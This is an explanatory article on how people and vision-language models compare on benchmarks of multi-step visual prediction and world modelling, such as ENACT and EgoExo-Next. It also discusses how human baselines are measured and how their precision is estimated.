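# People and AI models on multi-step visual prediction, and what the gap says about machine world models

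## World models and tests that ask for several steps of prediction

A world model is whatever inside a system represents the state of its surroundings and predicts how that state changes. People have something of the kind. Someone who watches a cup go into a cupboard and the door close can say an hour later where the cup is. Researchers dispute whether AI models have it too. Since 2025 they have built several benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) that show people and models the same scene and ask both to predict how it will look after several actions or events. People usually score far higher, and on some of the tests their lead grows with the number of steps. Whether this gap means the models have no world model depends on how the term is defined and what the tests require, both of which vary.

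The idea of a world model is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist and philosopher Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works by running a "small-scale model" of outside events in the nervous system. He broke prediction down into three steps. A person translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, derives further symbols from them by reasoning, and then translates the result back into an outside event, or at least recognises the event when it comes. An engineer who designs a bridge on paper goes through all three steps, and learns whether the bridge will bear a train without building it first.

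Craik thought machines could have this ability too. One of his examples is Kelvin's tide predictor, which uses pulleys and levers to add up oscillations of different frequencies, so that its output rises and falls as the water does. The machine looks nothing like a tide, but it counts as a model because its parts are related to one another in the same way as the parts of the process it imitates, at least in the respects that matter at the time. Craik added that every working model breaks down somewhere because it differs from what it models. Likewise, an AI system can have a world model without producing or storing pictures, and a system with a world model will still make mistakes.

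### States, actions and what an image shows

In the example of the cup and the cupboard, the state is how things are in the kitchen, with the cup on the second shelf and the door shut. An observation is the part of the state that an image shows. Once the door is shut, an image shows the door but not the cup. An action, such as opening the door or taking the cup out, changes the state. A transition is one such change, from the state before the action to the state after it.

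*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, uses a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent acting on a world that it sees only in part. The two main probability distributions are P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and P(o | s), which gives the probability of each observation o in state s. The agent doesn't observe s directly, so it has to infer s from everything it has seen and done so far. The latest image alone isn't enough, because a closed cupboard looks the same whether or not there is a cup inside. State tracking means keeping the inferred state up to date, including the parts that are no longer visible.

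The same actions and images can be used for two kinds of question. In a forward task, the test-taker is given the actions and works out the resulting images. In an inverse task, the test-taker works out the actions from the images.

### Three things with one name

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, quoted in Fortune (2026), says "world model" is one of the most important terms in AI but has too many meanings. Three of them matter for comparing people with machines.

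Engineers mostly use "world model" to mean a system trained to generate futures. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, a current example, uses text and image prompts to generate photorealistic surroundings that a user can explore and act on in real time. Other systems of this sort predict without pictures. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the usual construction. An encoder compresses each image into a latent state, a compact set of numbers. A recurrent memory carries forward information that the current image lacks, a dynamics component predicts the next latent state, and a decoder can turn the prediction back into an image. When the system runs on its own predictions instead of fresh images, it produces an imagined future, or rollout.

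A vision-language model (VLM), by contrast, has no separate built-in predictor. It takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Any world model it has is implicit, meaning that it learned in training to represent scenes and their changes well enough to forecast them. In *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) contrast VLMs, which have to forecast through language, with video generators, which output the next scene directly.

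In the third use, which is Craik's, a world model is a person's mental model. Oh illustrates it with a photograph of a diver in mid-air. The photograph shows neither a pool nor a splash, but a viewer infers that there is a pool below the edge of the picture, expects a splash within a second or two, and knows at once what would happen if the pool were empty.

Benchmark gaps between people and VLMs are mainly evidence about implicit world models, with the human mental model as the standard of comparison. Researchers disagree about what would show whether a VLM has such a model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, would not accept correct answers alone, because a lookup table can produce them.

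### Why one step is the weaker test

The horizon of a question is the number of actions or events between the starting scene and the scene to be predicted. At a horizon of one, a system can do well while keeping track of very little. If a cup has just been put in a cupboard and the next action is "close the door", the correct next image shows a closed door, and a system that no longer represents the cup can still predict that image perfectly. The error becomes visible only when someone opens the door again three actions later. Most single steps also change little of the scene, so a system can often come close to the correct image by copying the current one and adjusting one detail.

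Chu and colleagues build this difference into their definitions. A Predictor is accurate over one step or a few, with no guarantee that it stays accurate when each prediction becomes the input to the next. A Simulator must meet three further conditions. Its predictions must stay usable over the whole horizon. They must change correctly when the actions change, so if someone takes the cup out before closing the door, the later scenes should reflect that. They must also obey the laws of the setting, which for a kitchen means that cups do not sink through shelves. None of these conditions implies the others. For example, a system may produce a smooth and lawful future that does not depend on the actions.

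Passing a many-step prediction test shows more than passing a one-step test, but a failure is harder to interpret, because misreading the first image, forgetting an object and predicting one change badly can all produce the same wrong final answer.

Prediction horizons are also hard to compare across benchmarks because a "step" has no fixed size. In one test, a step is a change in how objects relate to each other, such as a robot taking hold of a drill. In another, it is one small movement in a video of someone cooking, and a few minutes of video contain a hundred steps.

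### Five ways of putting the question

Test designers have settled on five main formats, and every one of them calls on some skill besides prediction.

One way to test multi-step prediction is to have the test-taker put shuffled images in order. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a robot's starting view, a list of its actions and the later views, which the test-taker arranges to match the actions. This requires close comparison of similar images, but the test-taker doesn't have to create any, so drawing ability doesn't affect the score.

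Tests that ask for the next image to be picked from a set are easier to write and to mark. *EgoExo-Next* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,503 questions based on videos of cooking, sport and other everyday activities. The test-taker sees some frames in order and chooses among four candidates. In the prediction questions, all four candidates come from the same action, some from before the last frame shown and some from after it, and the right answer is the earliest of those after it. The test-taker therefore can't rely on picking the only future frame or the most advanced one. They can still succeed by placing the candidates on a timeline, which requires a good sense of how the action unfolds but not necessarily simulating it. In the hardest questions, the viewpoint also changes, as the frames come from a camera on the person's head and the candidates from a camera filming from outside.

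People averaged 98.55% on EgoExo-Next. The best model to take the whole test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 43.81%, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-6, which Gao and colleagues ran only on the hardest questions, got about 60% of those right, nearly double the next best model. The quality of the wrong options matters a great deal in this format. The team makes them by altering the action or the earlier state, so the false scenes closely resemble the true one.

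A third format has no candidate images. *EXPLORE-Bench* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the test-taker one photograph and a written list of 11 to 694 actions (113 on average), and asks for a description of the final scene. The test-taker sees nothing after the photograph, so this format requires the most sustained prediction of the five. The score combines how many of the annotated objects the description covers (a scene has more than 20 on average) with how accurately it gives their attributes and their relations to one another. Human participants scored 59.08 out of 100 on a sample of the questions, compared with 51.69 for the best model. Someone who predicts the scene correctly but omits some objects from the description loses points, so the low human score reflects thoroughness as well as foresight.

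*WorldCast* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve image and video systems on 320 cases that require a total of 1,352 successive pictures, such as the stages of assembling an object. A language model, guided by hints that human annotators wrote for each case, scores each sequence on whether it completes the task, shows plausible cause and effect, and preserves what should not change. The strongest system, GPT-Image-2.5, scored 72.8 out of 100, so multi-step visual prediction is within reach of current AI. But these systems generate pictures, often with a language model attached, so their results do not transfer directly to a VLM that answers in text. Most people could not take this test because they lack the drawing skill. A poor sequence from a system may likewise be a correct prediction drawn badly, a problem that Wang and colleagues avoid by supplying the images.

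In the tracking format, the test-taker watches all the events and has to update a record after each one, rather than predict what comes next. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has 1,500 questions about 834 video clips, and no question can be answered from a single frame. They ask, for example, which cup hides the ball after a series of swaps, where a marked piece of a Rubik's cube ends up, or how many pages someone turned. Small design details can remove the need to track. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) reports that many existing clips of the cup game contain transparent or distinctive cups, so a model can pick out the right one from a single frame. Its own test uses identical cups. Methods for this format are changing fast. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (November 2026)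 presents a vision-language model that follows the hidden object internally, while earlier solutions wrote out the cup's path as text or used a separate tracking tool.

*WOVEN* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the question format matters. It uses eight kinds of question about short generated clips, all with four options. GPT-5.4 got 83.8% right when it had to find the result of an action and 81.7% when it had to find the action behind a result. Its score fell to 57.1% for putting frames in order, and to 27.0%, barely above guessing, for finding the frames just before and just after a given one. People scored between 91% and 94% on all eight kinds. The gap between people and GPT-5.4 ranges from about 5 points, for predicting a physical event when the question names the principle at work, to about 65, for finding the neighbouring frames.

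Scoring only the final answer also hides errors in a model's account of what happens. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) had seven VLMs answer physics questions about pictured scenes and write out the initial state, the change and the resulting state. Depending on the model, between 18% and 42% of the correct answers came with a written account that failed a check for physical consistency. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of a correct representation. However, these figures do not measure the share of lucky guesses, and Bourigault does not treat the written accounts as records of the models' internal computation.

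### Which models take the tests, and why the result matters

Proprietary models are available only through their developers' services, and the strongest of them are called frontier models. Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download and run, so outside researchers can also examine their internal workings.

Either kind matters in practice when a model directs a robot or a software agent. In EXPLORE-Bench, Yu and colleagues give the example of pulling a book from the bottom of a stack, which retrieves the book but brings down the rest of the pile. They supply the actions as text instead of video to match the situation of an agent that has made a plan but not yet carried it out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, emphasizes irreversible actions, where an agent cannot safely find out what happens by trying. Oh similarly notes that real-world trial and error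 with robots and self-driving cars is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

Some applications do not need a long prediction horizon. A robot working in closed loop observes the scene after each action and corrects itself, so it can manage with predictions one or two steps ahead. A robot working in open loop has to predict many steps without new observations to correct errors in its record of the scene. Closed-loop correction is still limited, because observing again cannot undo events such as a pile falling over or reveal a cup inside a closed cupboard.

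## How the human score is obtained and what it represents

A human baseline is the score people get on a benchmark's items under a stated procedure. Every gap between people and models is measured against one. Researchers use the term for at least four different quantities, and the same model can score below one and above another.

An average person's score comes from a sample of ordinary people who are new to the task. A model that scores below it does worse than a typical person would. A trained annotator's score comes from a few people who have learned the rules and practised with the interface. It tends to be higher, which widens the gap, and some of the increase reflects practice. The best attainable score is what people could reach with unlimited time, the ability to zoom in and a chance to discuss hard items. A model has to beat this score before anyone can say it does something people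 can't. A solvability check only establishes that people can find the answers at all. A score clearly above chance level (the score of random guessing) is enough for that, so the size of the gap means little.

Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Another Text Benchmark*, tested ten people on part of a video benchmark with three tasks to check whether the tasks could be solved. In one task, people watched a clip and picked the frames that came just before or just after a given action. They got 44% right, where guessing gives 25%. In another, they saw the first frames of a simulation of stacked blocks and picked the frames that followed, and they got 80% right. In the third, they said whether a clip had included a particular moment of contact, such as a shoe leaving a foot. They also got 80% right on this task, where guessing gives 50%.

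Chakraborty and colleagues decline to compare these figures with the models' scores because a person remembers earlier questions, while a model starts afresh each time. This choice matters most for the 44%, which would put people about 11 points ahead of the best model if it were treated as an average person's score. It serves instead as a check that the task can be solved, and doesn't show how well a practised person would do.

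Wang and colleagues call the human score on ENACT an "empirical upper bound", but it is the accuracy of three trained annotators, who put between 84% and 92% of the sequences in completely correct order, depending on the task and the length. A more careful person might do better.

### How much the viewing conditions matter

Even with the same kind of people, the score depends on how the items are shown to them. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the papers behind 101 benchmarks of visual question answering, in which the test-taker answers questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one paper stated a time limit for its annotators, and only one stated the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that this is a gap in documentation and doesn't show that the studies were careless.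 But without knowing the procedure, a reader can't tell which of the four quantities the score is closest to.

To find out how much the missing details matter, the team took 96 items from each of ten benchmarks and reduced every item to two options, so that guessing would average 50% on every benchmark. They showed the image either for as long as the participant liked or for 80 milliseconds, which is long enough to get the gist of a scene but generally too short to move the eyes. They showed the question either only after the image or both before and after it.

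One hundred people answered 240 items each online, and 20 did the same in a laboratory with a chin rest and a calibrated monitor. Another 33 each answered 192 of the items online, with each item's original two to five options. In total, 153 participants completed 35,136 trials. The accuracies below come from the first group of 100.

| Condition | Image | Question | Accuracy | Items on which all participants agreed |
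|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | After the image | 66.9% | 21.6% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Before and after | 68.7% | 24.2% |
| Free viewing | Self-paced | After the image | 75.8% | 34.6% |
| Guided search | Self-paced | Before and after | 81.0% | 44.8% |

Having time to look had a larger effect than knowing the question in advance. It raised accuracy by 8.8 points when people saw the question only after looking at the image. Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points for people who could take their time, but only 1.8 for those who had a glimpse. On RealWorldQA, one of the ten benchmarks, the difference between a glimpse and guided search reached 24 points. The physical size of the image mattered much less, with a difference in accuracy of 2.7 points between the smallest and the largest.

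These differences are big enough to change whether a model outscores people. Kang and colleagues ran 20 models on the same items. Thirteen scored above people who had a glimpse, but only six of those also scored above people in guided search. Whether the other seven of the thirteen are "better than people" depends on the viewing condition, which most benchmark papers don't report. Accuracy also fell when the original answer options were used instead of two, by 16 to 21 points for people and 18 to 26 for models.

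Three of the ten benchmarks each came with a single published human score, which the team compared with its own results. The comparison is rough because the published scores cover all the items in their original format. On Winoground, which tests whether a caption fits an image, the published score of 89.5% is close to the 87.5% that people reached in guided search. On MMVP, the published score is 95.7% and the guided search score is 82.5%. On V\*, which tests small details in large images, the scores are 98.95% and 60.6%.

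The V\* difference probably arose because participants could not zoom in, so some details may have been too small to make out on their screens. On one V\* item, at most two of five people chose the right answer in any condition, while 13 of the 14 models that read the image and the question together got it right. Among the items that the eleven strongest of those models got right and most people missed, 76% came from the three benchmarks with the most fine detail, although these supply only 30% of all items. The guided-search score is therefore not a ceiling on human ability. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5%, against 81.0% for people in guided search, but people who could enlarge the image might well catch up on the items where detail is the obstacle.

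The protocol that Kang and colleagues recommend follows from these results:

- Show the question first and let people look for as long as they like. This is closest to how researchers test models, and it is also the condition in which participants agreed with one another most.
- Give people and models the same items, options and scoring.
- Where small details matter, allow zooming or full-resolution viewing, or else label the human score as limited by the display.
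- Report the exposure time, question order, image size and resolution, viewing distance, answer format, number of participants per item and how far they agreed.

Researchers can't replace the human participants with a model. The team prompted 12 models to predict what a person would answer in each condition, for example after an 80-millisecond glimpse. The models changed some of their answers, but their predictions came no closer to what people in that condition had answered. The models' accuracy varied by at most 3 points across the conditions, while people's varied by 14.

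These items all concern single images. In a test with many steps, procedure probably matters at least as much, because there is more to remember. A person who can look back at the starting scene, or note down what has happened so far, has an easier task than one who sees each image only once.

### Who answered the multi-step benchmarks

*Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes VGEBench, a benchmark that goes further than most in giving people and a model equal conditions. The test-taker operates simulated devices, such as air fryers and alarm clocks, without a manual. They see one side of the device at a time, choose a point to press, pull or turn, and learn from the feedback whether the action worked. VGEBench is therefore a closed-loop test, unlike the others in the table below.

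| Benchmark | Who answered | What they answered, and how |
|---|---|---|
| EgoExo-Next, Li and colleagues | Three adults who had no part in writing or checking the questions | Each answered all 2,503 questions, with all images available and no strict time limit |
| ENACT, Wang and colleagues | Three trained annotators | Each answered a separate set of items, under the same instructions as the models |
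| VGEBench, Zheng and colleagues | Human participants | 149 episodes, about 1% of the benchmark, with the same interface and limit on actions as Gemini 3 Flash |
| EXPLORE-Bench, Yu, Zhu and colleagues | Human participants | 100 sampled items, each answered with a description of the final scene |
| The visual state tracking benchmark, Yu, Ma and colleagues | Authors of the benchmark who had not written the questions | Questions about changes over the course of a video clip |

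None of these procedures measures how well an average member of the public would do. The authors who answered the state tracking questions are closer to trained annotators, since they knew what the test was for and what kinds of mistakes it was meant to catch. The three adults who took EgoExo-Next were new to the questions, but answering 2,503 of them gives a person a lot of practice.

People and models given the same instructions may still work under different conditions. In ENACT's forward task, annotators had all the material in front of them and filled a row of empty slots one by one, so the half-filled row served as a record of the scene so far. The models were told to return only the finished order, with no reasoning or explanation. A model that reasons internally before it answers can build up a similar record, but one that answers at once cannot. In EgoExo-Next, people could take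 as long as they wanted, while Li and colleagues capped the responses of models they reached through developers' services at 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is enough to give the letter of an option but not to work through the images in writing.

On VGEBench, people and Gemini 3 Flash could each take up to five times as many actions as the shortest solution required. People completed 74.5% of the episodes and the model completed 56.4%. Matching the conditions makes this gap easier to interpret than most, but it also puts people at a disadvantage, because at home they could pick the device up and feel which parts move. Clicks on a spot with nothing to operate made up 26% of people's errors and 36% of the model's. The human score here measures how well people operate devices through a screen, and it would probably be higher with the real objects.

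### What agreement between annotators shows

Because ENACT's three annotators worked on separate items, each item at first had only one human answer, and nobody could tell whether another annotator would have given the same one. Wang and colleagues therefore drew five items from each annotator's share for each of the two tasks and each of the eight sequence lengths, 240 in all, and had the other two annotators answer them as well. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

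α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed between annotators, and D_e is the disagreement expected if they had given the same mix of answers at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Alpha corrects for chance because raw agreement can mislead. Suppose two annotators label items "yes" or "no" and disagree on 10% of them. If they use the two labels equally often, chance would make them disagree on half the items, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. If they say "yes" 90% of the time, chance would make them disagree on only 18%, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.44. (Both figures leave out a small correction for the number of items.) ENACT's answers are orderings, so the team used a version of alpha for ranked data, which counts a small difference in rank as less disagreement than a large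 one.

The result was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 0.87. The annotators disagreed about 17% as much as they would have by chance. By convention, a value above 0.80 indicates high reliability, though the interval extends slightly below that. All three annotators gave exactly the same answer on 184 of the 240 items (77%).

Alpha measures how consistent the annotators are with each other, so three annotators who all made the same mistakes would get a perfect 1. ENACT measures accuracy separately, using correct orders from a simulator. The annotators were right on roughly 88% of whole sequences. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be right on only about 68% (0.88 cubed). The agreement of 77% suggests that their mistakes cluster on certain items, which are either hard for everyone or lead people to the same wrong answer.

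### How removing unclear items raises the human score

People score 98.55% on EgoExo-Next, partly because Li and colleagues revised or removed any question for which a person could not reliably identify the right image. Three reviewers who had not written the questions checked each one using only the images that a test-taker would see. They flagged unclear actions, poor images and candidates that nobody could tell apart.

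A made-up example shows how much filtering the questions can raise the human score, even when people get no better at the task. Suppose 80% of the draft questions are clear and people get them right 99% of the time, while the other 20% are ambiguous and people get half of them right. The human score on the draft is 89.2%. If the designers keep only the questions that one reviewer answers correctly, a new group of people can expect to score 93.5%. If three reviewers all have to be right, the expected score is 97.5%, and about a fifth of the questions are removed.

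More generally, let p be the share of people who would answer a given question correctly, and suppose that k reviewers must all answer it correctly for it to survive. If reviewers and later participants have the same ability and answer independently, the expected human score on the surviving questions is

E[p^(k+1)] / E[p^k]

where E stands for the average over the draft questions. This is never lower than the original average, E[p], and it moves towards the score on the easiest questions as k grows. Using different people as reviewers and as participants, as Li and colleagues did, prevents anyone from being tested on questions they have already seen. It doesn't remove this effect.

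Filtering makes sense because an ambiguous question doesn't test foresight, and a model shouldn't lose points for failing to guess which of two reasonable outcomes the designers had in mind. But reviewers remove only the questions that confuse people, so the filter favors human success. Suppose a model gets 45% of the clear questions in the example right and 30% of the ambiguous ones. When three reviewers filter the draft, the model's score rises only from 42% to 44.5%, so the gap between people and the model grows from 47 points to 53. A human score close to 100% on a filtered test shows that the remaining questions are clear to people, but not that people can foresee nearly everything that happens in a kitchen or on a sports field.

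Wang and colleagues select their sequences by rule instead. A change in the scene must last at least 40 frames (about 1.3 seconds), and the objects involved must generally be visible before and after it. These rules remove many unclear cases but don't consider whether people get them right, which may be one reason the annotators' score on whole sequences stays well below 100%.

### How precise a small baseline is

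Human answers are expensive to collect, so many human baselines come from only a few people or cover a small part of the benchmark. Each limit adds uncertainty to the human score.

The precision of the human score depends partly on the number of questions sampled. If people get 80 of 100 sampled questions right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The margin for a 95% confidence interval is about 1.96 times that, so the score on the whole benchmark could plausibly lie anywhere from 72% to 88%. Halving this margin takes four times as many questions.

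The same calculation works with real data from VGEBench. People completed 111 of the 149 episodes and Gemini 3 Flash completed 84, a difference of 18 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a margin of error of about 11 points. People's lead over this model is therefore well supported, but it could be as small as 7 or 8 points or as large as 29. Comparing the two episode by episode would probably narrow this range, since both faced the same devices. The episodes look representative of the full benchmark, at least for the model, which scored 56.4% on them and 54.3% overall.

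EXPLORE-Bench gives each description a graded score, so the margin of error depends on how much the scores vary between items. With 100 items, a standard deviation of 15 points would give a margin of error of about 3 points, and a standard deviation of 30 would give about 6. People outscore the best model on this benchmark by about 7 points.

Adding items does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing few people. Suppose three participants each answer thousands of questions and score 70%, 80% and 90%. Their average is 80% and their standard deviation is 10 points, which gives a standard error of 10/√3, or 5.8. The multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96, because three scores give a poor estimate of how much people differ. The margin is therefore about 25 points either way, so the population average could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

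The three people who took EgoExo-Next scored much closer together, averaging 98.43%, 98.58% and 98.62%. The same formula gives a margin of only a quarter of a point, which is negligible compared with the gap of more than 50 points to the best model that took the whole test. However, this margin covers only people like these three, and three willing and careful adults may not resemble the general population. ENACT has the further weakness that each annotator answered different items. A low score on one annotator's share could therefore come from the annotator or from the items, and only the 240 shared items help to separate the two.

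### A human reference for video predictions

People and video models are hard to compare directly because the models generate video instead of choosing among options, and most people can't produce a video. In *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026) found a way to compare them. They filmed 62 falls of a ball, a red cube or a spinning top, and cut each recording at the moment the object was released or hit the surface. Six video models had to continue the recordings from the cut.

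Fifteen people did a simpler version of the task for 20 of these situations. They saw only the last frame before the cut and a description of what had just happened. They wrote down what they thought would happen next, drew the object's path and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

The team reduced each written answer to the first physical consequence it mentioned, such as a fall, a rebound, movement along the surface or no movement. They sorted the videos into the same categories by the direction the object had moved once it had travelled more than half its own size: down for a fall, up for a rebound, sideways for movement along the surface. An object that never moved that far counted as not moving. A video's score is the share of participants who predicted the consequence it shows.

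By this measure, the real recordings scored 61% after a release and 47% after an impact. The best models scored 52% (Veo 3.1, after a release) and 39% (Cosmos 3, after an impact). So people's answers often differ from what happened when the situations haven't been filtered for clarity and there are no options to choose from. A model's continuation can also match people's predictions and still be wrong about the event. In one case the red cube stayed where it landed, as 27% of participants had predicted, while the continuations by Cosmos 3 and Runway Gen-4.5 each matched the predictions of 40%.

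The coding exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. A participant who wrote "it falls" and one who wrote "it bounces" after the same release may have had the same sequence in mind and started describing it at different points. The comparison between people and models is fairest for Runway and Veo, which worked from a single frame as the participants did. The other four models saw about 0.3 to 0.55 seconds of video.

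For the drawings, Arriaga Santana and colleagues moved all paths to the same starting point, scaled them by the object's size and computed the Fréchet distance between them. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other, with neither turning back. It compares the shapes of the paths and ignores their timing. After a release, the median distance was 0.86 object sizes between two people's drawings and 0.75 between a drawing and the real path. After an impact, both distances were about twice as large.

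Veo's paths after a release were closer to the real ones than people's drawings were, with a median distance of 0.40 object sizes. But this figure covers only the 7 of 11 cases in which Veo produced a measurable path within the time that counted. The team therefore treats whether a model produces any motion as the main result, and the shape of the path as secondary. People's distance from the real path includes unsteady drawing as well as any error in what they expected to happen.

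## ENACT: ordering what a robot sees and does over up to ten steps

ENACT shows more clearly than the other multi-step benchmarks how people's lead over models can grow as sequences get longer. On sequences of three images, people get 93.6% of the individual steps right and GPT-5 gets 84.6%. On sequences of ten, people get 95.1% and GPT-5 gets 46.9%. Wang and colleagues released ENACT in November 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their control experiments rule out some explanations for the decline in accuracy, such as unrealistic images, but not others.

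### From a household recording to a question

The questions come from BEHAVIOR, a simulator in which a two-armed robot does household jobs such as making pizza, chopping an onion or putting away toys. Wang and colleagues used one recording of each of 29 activities, at 30 images per second.

The simulator's data give the exact state of the scene at every moment of a recording. The team converts each state into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their properties and the relations between them. In Wang and colleagues' example, the fridge has the property "Open", "OnTop" links a pizza to a plate, and "RightGrasping" links the robot to the same plate. ENACT uses eleven kinds of property and relation. Two describe the robot's grip, five describe where things are and what they contain or are covered by, and three record whether something is open, switched on or cooked. The last marks an object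 that has turned into another, such as a pineapple that has become diced pineapple.

A key frame is an image taken at a moment when the graph changes. Long stretches of the recording have no key frames because an arm moving through empty air changes nothing in the graph. The team requires a change to last about 1.3 seconds and also filters out flickers in the graph, which can occur when food shakes on a plate the robot is carrying. It also skips any frame whose change is nearly the same as the previous key frame's.

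This typically leaves 30 or more key frames per recording. A question uses 3 to 10 of them, in chronological order but not necessarily consecutive. Something must visibly change from each frame to the next. The objects involved must be in view before and after the change, except that an object that turns into another may be briefly hidden.

Because frames can be skipped, a single recording can supply a huge number of questions. Thirty key frames allow up to 30,045,015 different sequences of ten. To draw from the valid ones fairly, the team first counts them:

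N(ℓ, i) = Σ_{j<i} N(ℓ − 1, j) × E(j, i), with N(1, i) = 1

N(ℓ, i) is the number of valid sequences of ℓ frames that end at frame i, and E(j, i) is 1 if frame i may follow frame j and 0 if not. The program picks the last frame with probability proportional to its count, then works backwards, picking each earlier frame the same way, so every valid sequence is equally likely.

The benchmark has 8,972 questions, or about 310 per recording, split evenly between its two tasks. Each task has 500 to 575 questions at each length. Many questions share the same rooms, objects and images, so the results cover fewer than 8,972 distinct situations.

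### The two tasks and a kitchen example

A sequence of length L has L images, including the starting view, and L − 1 actions between them, so a ten-image question has a horizon of nine actions. An "action" in ENACT is the set of visible differences between two successive scene graphs, written in English. It describes a result ("The fridge becomes open"), not a movement of the robot's arm.

In the forward task, the actions are in order and the images after the starting view are shuffled. In the inverse task, the images are in order and the actions are shuffled.

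One of the forward questions has six images from a kitchen. The table lists its five actions, in slightly shortened wording, with the image that belongs after each.

| Action | What changes | Image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fridge opens. | 3 |
| 2 | The steak becomes diced steak, which covers the cutting board. | 4 |
| 3 | The right gripper takes the carving knife from the countertop. The pineapple becomes diced pineapple, which is now on the cutting board and in the sink. | 1 |
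| 4 | The right gripper puts the knife back on the countertop. | 5 |
| 5 | The right gripper takes the bowl out of the sink. The diced pineapple is no longer on the cutting board or in the sink. | 2 |

The correct answer is [3, 4, 1, 5, 2]. The knife lies on the countertop in both image 4 and image 5, so someone who checks only the knife could swap them. The robot has diced the pineapple by image 5 but not by image 4, so image 4 comes earlier. The third action also shows that skipping key frames can merge several events into one step.

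In the forward task, the text gives the result of each action, so the test-taker doesn't need to know what dicing does to a pineapple and only has to recognize the diced pineapple in an image. The changed objects are also nearly always in view before and after each action, so a test-taker can in principle work out each step by comparing two images with a sentence. ENACT therefore relies less on memory of hidden objects, such as a cup in a closed cupboard, than its long sequences might suggest.

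### How the answers are scored

Some questions have more than one defensible order, so the scoring program, or verifier, doesn't simply compare lists of numbers. It works out which changes the answer implies at each step and compares them with the true ones. For step i, let C_i be the visible changes in the reference sequence, F_i all its changes, including those out of view, and P_i the changes that the answer implies. The step passes if

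- C_i ⊆ P_i in the forward task, so the chosen images must show every visible change and may show others;
- P_i ⊆ F_i in the inverse task, so the chosen description may leave something out but may not add anything false.

In one nine-image question, for example, the robot lets go of a paper bag twice, first when it sets the bag on a table and again after grasping it there. The description of the first release also mentions the table, while the description of the second mentions only the release. If a model swaps them, the shorter description still counts as correct, because it is also true of the first release. The longer one is wrong for the second release, because the bag was already on the table. The sequence as a whole is wrong, but seven of its eight steps count as correct.

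Task accuracy (TA) is the share of questions on which every step passes, and pairwise accuracy (PA) is the share of single steps that pass:

TA = (1/|D|) × Σ_x 1[the verifier accepts x]

PA = Σ_x c(x) / Σ_x (L(x) − 1)

D is the set of questions, c(x) is the number of steps that pass in question x, and L(x) is its length. (Wang and colleagues print L(x) as the divisor, but L images have only L − 1 steps between them and a perfect answer scores 1, so the divisor has to be the number of steps.)

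The verifier accepts some answers that match the true change only in part, which helps models more than people. These partial matches make up 15% of the single steps it accepts from GPT-5 and under 4% of those it accepts from people, so stricter scoring would probably widen the gap in pairwise accuracy. Among accepted whole sequences, they make up around 2% for both.

Low pairwise scores don't reliably show which model is better. When an answer has the wrong number of entries, the scoring program aligns it with the reference in the most favourable way, which may explain some odd results. On ten-image forward questions, for example, Llama 4 Scout scores 31.2% and the generally much stronger InternVL3.5-241B scores 25.2%, though neither put any sequence fully in order.

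### Results by length

Wang and colleagues tested 7 proprietary and 23 open-weight models. The table gives pairwise accuracy, in percent, for the three annotators and four of the stronger models. InternVL3.5-241B and GLM-4.5V are open-weight.

| | Forward, 3 images | Forward, 6 | Forward, 10 | Inverse, 3 images | Inverse, 6 | Inverse, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.6 | 93.9 | 95.1 | 92.1 | 94.3 | 96.3 |
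| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 64.2 | 46.9 | 86.3 | 68.8 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1 | 60.8 | 37.0 | 87.9 | 70.0 | 56.6 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 75.8 | 45.9 | 25.2 | 82.3 | 53.4 | 30.6 |
| GLM-4.5V | 74.3 | 38.8 | 19.7 | 80.6 | 51.5 | 37.9 |

In the forward task, people's lead over GPT-5 grows from 9 points at three images to 30 at six and 48 at ten. Their lead over InternVL3.5 grows from 18 points to 70. People's pairwise accuracy hardly changes with sequence length.

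Task accuracy, the share of sequences put fully in order, falls much faster as sequences get longer. GPT-5 gets 80.6% of three-image forward sequences right, 33.6% of six-image sequences and 5.0% of ten-image sequences. People get 90.4%, 85.7% and 84.0% at the same lengths. None of the 23 open-weight models got any of the 500 ten-image forward questions completely right. Guessing is also far less likely to succeed on long sequences. A three-image sequence has two images to arrange, so a random order is right half the time, while a ten-image sequence has nine to arrange and 362,880 possible orders.

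Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble tracking a changing scene and have limited spatial memory. The decline is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Longer questions also contain more images that look alike, so a model that sometimes misreads an image would do worse on them even with perfect memory.

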